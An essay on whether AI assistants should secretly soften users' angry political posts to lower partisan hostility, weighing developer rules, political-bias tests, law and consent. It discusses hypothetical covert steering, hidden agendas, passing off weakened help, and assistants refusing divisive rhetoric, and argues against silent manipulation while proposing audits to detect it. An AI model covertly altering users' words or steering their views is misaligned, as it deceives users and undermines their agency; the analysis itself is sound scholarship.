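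An assistant can easily tell a user that it changed "in half" to 15% because that is the figure on the county's website, or that it has included a calmer version in case they want one. It is hard to imagine it telling them that it secretly made their post milder than they asked so that they would dislike Republicans less.

But the test is imperfect. People can be upset by proper influence, and the woman may be annoyed to learn that her best line was false. People can also welcome improper influence, and many partisans might be delighted to hear that their assistant had been secretly making everyone more favorable to their party. Their approval wouldn't make it right, partly because the assistant would be influencing the other party's supporters too.

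The post also affects the Republicans who read it, so an assistant that did exactly as asked would have to explain to them why it helped spread a false figure. Askell and colleagues suggest a "dual newspaper test" that partly covers this, with one imaginary reporter writing about harm done by AI assistants and another about preachy, paternalistic ones. A sharp post with the correct figure would interest neither reporter, but the first might write about an assistant that sharpened a falsehood, and the second about one that lectured a library supporter on civility.

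### The case for steering

No assistant is neutral. The experiments on agreeable chatbots found that an assistant can make people's opinions more extreme without anyone intending it. Even when a user asks it to "make it punchier", the assistant could add either a vivid detail about the children's reading hour or a second insult. If some influence is unavoidable, a developer might as well choose the kind that leaves people less hostile.

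This argument shows that developers are responsible for side effects more convincingly than it shows that they should replace one influence with another. If a bathroom scale reads two pounds too heavy, the manufacturer should fix it, not set it to whatever reading will best motivate the customer. Similarly, a developer that discovers its assistant inflames people can try to remove that effect without trying to make them fonder of the other party.

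Harm to other people is a stronger argument. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. They also suggest Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because its answer works more like a policy than a single choice. If 1,000 people asked for help with angry posts about a county board, most would be venting or trying to save a library. Softening all their posts would interfere with a lot of ordinary politics while preventing little harm. If a post included a board member's home address, refusing to help with that part would be easy to justify, since even a few dangerous readers could do serious damage.

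People also accept mediators, whose job is partly to calm both sides. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often preferred the AI's group statements to those written by humans. But a mediator openly works for both sides, while the woman's assistant works for her. When Claude negotiates on someone's behalf, the constitution requires it to be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. By analogy, the assistant shouldn't lie about the Republicans on the board, but it doesn't have to argue their case.

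### The case against

Nobody has given developers a mandate to manage political feelings. The woman asked for a sharper post, and her neighbors never voted for an AI company to improve relations between the parties. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument in explaining its approach to the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. OpenAI writes that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society.

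People also disagree about the values involved. Whether less animosity is better depends partly on whether the anger is deserved, and an assistant seldom knows enough to judge. If a town closes a library that is the only warm place where a teenager can do his homework, someone who is furious about it may be responding to the facts more accurately than someone who takes it calmly.

An assistant's mistakes can do more harm because it has so many users. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an assistant has 50 million American users who each ask for help with one political post a month, and that 5% of these posts are angry. A single setting would then affect 30 million angry posts a year. A newspaper editor who rewrote 20 letters a day would need more than 4,000 years to rewrite that many. Readers can also switch to another newspaper, whereas a few companies make most of the assistants people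 use. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

The last objection is that methods for lowering animosity could be put to other political uses. To lower it reliably, a developer would need to measure users' political feelings, learn which replies change them and train its model accordingly. The same methods could make people more patriotic, less interested in voting or more comfortable with a war. A company could develop them with good intentions and later come under new owners or government pressure.

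Precedent arguments can rule out too much, since spell-checkers could also be used for propaganda and nobody wants to ban them. But a spell-checker has an obvious job, and users would soon notice if it started changing their opinions. They would find it much harder to notice this kind of misuse in a system whose job was to change how they feel.

### Influence that has to be renewed

The ethical problem is harder because the effects fade. With the half-lives estimated earlier (3.5 and 8.5 days), an assistant that renewed its influence each time half of it had gone would do so between 43 and 104 times a year. If a treatment changed people's feelings permanently, a developer could ask for consent once, deliver the treatment and stop.

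Softening one of the woman's posts would do little to calm her beyond that week. To keep her calm, the assistant would have to soften her next post too, then her comment under a neighbor's photo and her email to the school board. After a year, much of what she had said in public about politics would be milder than what she meant, and she wouldn't know it.

Ongoing influence can be acceptable. People go to church every Sunday or meet a running partner at six every morning because they know their good intentions will fade. But they choose to go, and they can see how the habit affects them. Someone who agreed in January to a "more constructive" assistant may have forgotten about it by June, though it still influences her political feelings several times a week. Consent to a lasting program therefore needs to be renewed, perhaps through a monthly message that describes what the assistant has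 been doing and gives users the option to stop it.

Repetition also encourages dependence. According to the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 the company added a section to its Model Spec discouraging language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. An assistant that kept users calm by becoming their most soothing companion could conflict with both documents.

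Fading may even be a hint that people never fully accepted the change. If the woman had concluded that she was wrong about Republican voters, she would have a reason to stay less angry after the conversation ended. But people also forget good arguments, so this is only a hint. Fading also helps a cautious developer, because a mistaken program would probably stop affecting people's feelings soon after the developer switched it off. That makes a short, voluntary trial easier to defend than a permanent default.

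### What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI has opposed steering since it published the first Model Spec in 2024, which included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this would have made it awkward for a model to tell the woman that her figure was wrong. In a later version, OpenAI replaced the default with the principle "Seek the truth together", under which models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and help them make their own best decisions.

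According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI's models may not steer people by selectively emphasizing or omitting important perspectives, and companies that build products on them may not present the AI as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. In September 2025 OpenAI also added a section titled "No other objectives" to its rules about whose instructions the models follow.

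The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company organized this version around five values because models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

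*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec about a case very like the angry post, in which a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise such considerations and help the user think, but it may not act on a guess about the user's later wishes as if the user had already expressed them. An assistant that silently softened the woman's post would break this rule, because it would be acting on a guess that she would prefer a milder post in the morning.

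Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy as long as the user is willing to think it over. It gets harder if she replies, "I've thought about it, and I want it nastier." Two of the five values then conflict, since faithfulness to her intent favors a nastier version, while minimizing harm requires the model to consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Respect for her agency suggests that one reminder is enough. If the model won't write part of what she wants, it should tell her.

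### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic's constitution rules out softening a user's text without telling them. Claude shouldn't pursue hidden agendas or create false impressions through framing or selective emphasis. It must say so if it helps with only part of a task, and it may not pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best. The constitution also uses editing as an example, noting that someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

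They also hold Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative is more to blame than one who does it on the client's instructions. An assistant that quietly changes a political message is also acting on its own initiative, unlike one that writes a harsh post because a user asked for it.

On politics, Claude should by default provide balanced information, use neutral terms where possible and keep its opinions on divisive topics to itself. It can still write a one-sided post for someone else. The constitution distinguishes Claude's sincere claims from text that both Claude and the user know isn't a statement of its views, such as a persuasive essay. Claude could therefore write that the board's decision is a disgrace without lying. But it should also volunteer information the user would want,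 so it should tell the user about the 15%.

| Response | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Do as asked | Faithful to her request, but leaves her unaware of the error | Not a lie by Claude, but withholds something she would want to know |
| Correct the error | Fits, as a way to help her decide | Fits, as useful information she didn't have to ask for |
| Offer a calmer draft | Fits when appropriate, if she makes the choice | Fits if it comes without a lecture |
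| Soften without saying so | Conflicts with her agency and with the rule against agendas | Conflicts with the rules on deception, hidden agendas and weakened help |

Anthropic's rules leave some uncertainty about the first response. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that Anthropic has trained into its models since early 2024. One is a refusal to generate rhetoric that could "sow division", which a post accusing half the town of hating children arguably does. Another is a belief that it isn't Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. A model with both traits might decline to write the line about voters, but it wouldn't try to talk the woman out of believing it.

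The constitution isn't neutral about everything, since Askell and colleagues want Claude to help people be "smarter and saner" and to strengthen good public discussion where it can. But they add that people should see more truly "by their own lights". That aim concerns how users think and leaves open what they conclude, so it doesn't give Claude permission to cool their political feelings. By this standard, a woman who checks every fact and still can't stand the county's Republicans has been well served.

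Other organizations that build products on Claude can change many of its defaults. A debate club could turn off balanced perspectives, and a civic group could presumably ask for a calm tone. But they can't have Claude deceive users in ways that could cause real harm or that users would object to, so they couldn't have it secretly try to calm users' political feelings either.

### Tests that would miss it

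Both companies test their models for political bias, but the tests mainly measure unequal treatment of left and right. An assistant that secretly softened angry posts about both parties could score well on these tests.

For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each phrased from five political angles, from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model then graded the answers for five faults:

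| Fault | What it would look like in the woman's case |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Putting her word "cut" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Agreeing that the board is waging war on children |
| Personal political expression | Announcing that the assistant opposes the cut too |
| Asymmetric coverage | Explaining only one side when she asked about both |
| Political refusal | Declining to discuss the library at all |

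GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138 on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is weak evidence of how the model treats someone who is furious with a county board. Moderate bias appeared when people used emotionally charged language, and escalation was one of its three most common forms. Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect.

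The penalty for escalation makes sense when someone asks a question. If the woman asks why the budget fell, the answer shouldn't be angrier than she is. The penalty makes less sense when she asks for a punchier post, because she has requested the escalation. A developer that trained a model to avoid escalation everywhere might accidentally teach it to soften users' messages without telling them, since a milder draft would seem less biased to the grader. None of the five faults covers such undisclosed changes.

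Anthropic tests a model by giving it two requests on the same topic from opposite sides and comparing the answers. Its 2025 test used 1,350 pairs, including requests for persuasive essays, stories and jokes, so it comes closer to the angry post than OpenAI's questions do. The main score was the share of pairs the model handled even-handedly, with similar depth, engagement and quality of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

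This test should catch a model that sharpened the woman's post and softened the one about the property tax, but if the model softened both, the pair would look balanced. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a similar problem with GPT-5 as a grader. It sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request.

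Researchers could easily add a direct test by asking a model to make hundreds of political posts sharper, having people rate the anger in each post before and after, and counting how often it fell without the model telling the user. They could include posts about football teams and landlords to check whether the model softens everything or only politics.

### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans some forms of manipulation by AI. The ban covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must aim to materially distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm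 to them or to others. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Silent softening might meet most of these conditions, since it is deceptive and leads the woman to publish a post she wouldn't have chosen. But it would be hard to show that a milder post about a library did anyone significant harm. Correcting her figure or offering another draft would fall well short of meeting the conditions, and the European Commission's guidelines on the ban exclude lawful persuasion.

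The harm threshold makes the ban easier to apply to assistants that inflame people than to those that calm them. Regulators could plausibly target an assistant that secretly inflamed people until some of them attacked a polling station. An assistant that secretly calmed people might also do harm, for instance if tenants stopped organizing against a dangerous landlord, but that harm would consist of things that didn't happen and would be hard to trace to the assistant.

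A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. The order doesn't apply to the assistant the woman uses at home, but it could still affect that assistant if the developer doesn't want to maintain a separate model for the government.

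The rule allows a sharper post because she asked for it. Whether it allows silent softening depends on whether a preference for civility counts as ideological, and officials from different parties might disagree about that. Telling users about the softening would help a developer, because the rule exempts judgments that users can see.

Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported in October that it wasn't clear how companies could comply with the order. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December telling agencies to write the order's two principles into their contracts and collect documentation from vendors. This gives agencies a way to enforce the order, but it doesn't settle what neutrality means.

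Governments can also influence developers without passing laws. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicized its work on even-handedness while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Even-handedness is worth having whoever is in power. But if developers adjust their idea of fairness to suit each administration, a program for managing users' feelings would face the same pressure.

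### What users want

The available evidence on what users want is only loosely related to steering. Respondents in the survey mentioned earlier wanted more corrections and alternative viewpoints, which fits giving users the corrected figure and perhaps the calmer draft. But people in experiments preferred agreeable chatbots, which fits doing as asked.

OpenAI has asked members of the public to judge answers to prompts where the ideal behavior is a matter of opinion. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. The company changed parts of its Model Spec in response.

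The same method would suit the angry post. Participants could rank the four responses twice, first after seeing only the finished posts, then after learning what the assistant had done. Some people might prefer the softened post until they learned that the assistant had hidden the change. Researchers should include supporters of both parties and ask half of the participants to imagine being the Republican neighbor who reads the post. A large difference between that half's rankings and those of participants imagining themselves as the writer would show how much of the support for softening comes from people who want it done to someone else.

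### Who could authorize it?

The simplest source of authority is the user. Suppose the woman knows that she writes things after ten at night that she regrets the next morning, and she turns on a setting that softens her late posts. She has chosen in advance to have her later wishes overruled. The assistant could then soften her post without asking each time, and it wouldn't be steering her, because she requested the outcome. It should still mark the changes, in case she means what she wrote. OpenAI already offers something similar on a small scale by letting people adjust ChatGPT's tone without changing the facts it gives.

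The main objection is that the angriest people won't turn the setting on. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to reduce animosity across a country, and better marketing can't fix it if the program only works on people who would refuse it. Respecting people's choices, however, means letting them refuse. Turning the setting on for everyone by default would reach more people, but many would leave it on only because they had never heard of it, which is weak consent.

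Disclosure has to reach users when they can act on it. If it appears only on page 14 of the terms of service, a company can claim that it told everyone, but almost nobody will know. A note beside the draft, such as "calmer than your original; tap to undo", tells users about the change while they can still reverse it. One objection is that disclosure informs people without giving them any power. If every major assistant softened political posts and announced it, users who disliked the practice would have no major alternative. Disclosure is therefore worth much only if users can also turn the softening off.

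Public input could give an assistant's default behavior more legitimacy than a company's own judgment would. A developer might convene a few hundred randomly chosen citizens from both parties, explain the evidence and let them decide whether an assistant should offer calmer drafts without being asked. This would give the public more power than inviting comments that the company could ignore. But a majority may want to calm a minority whose complaints it finds tiresome. The white residents of Birmingham in 1963 might well have voted for an assistant that softened the marchers' leaflets. Public input is safer for choosing among disclosed, optional features than for approving influence that people can't refuse.

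Outside auditors could check that developers keep their promises. Companies now largely grade themselves, using models as judges, although Anthropic has released its test so that others can run it. Independent researchers could send assistants thousands of angry posts and look for unannounced changes. With access to the training process, they could also check whether anyone had rewarded a model for lowering hostility. But an audit only checks whether a company follows a rule. A company that announced it would make its users like the other party more, and succeeded, could pass every audit even if it had no right to make that rule.
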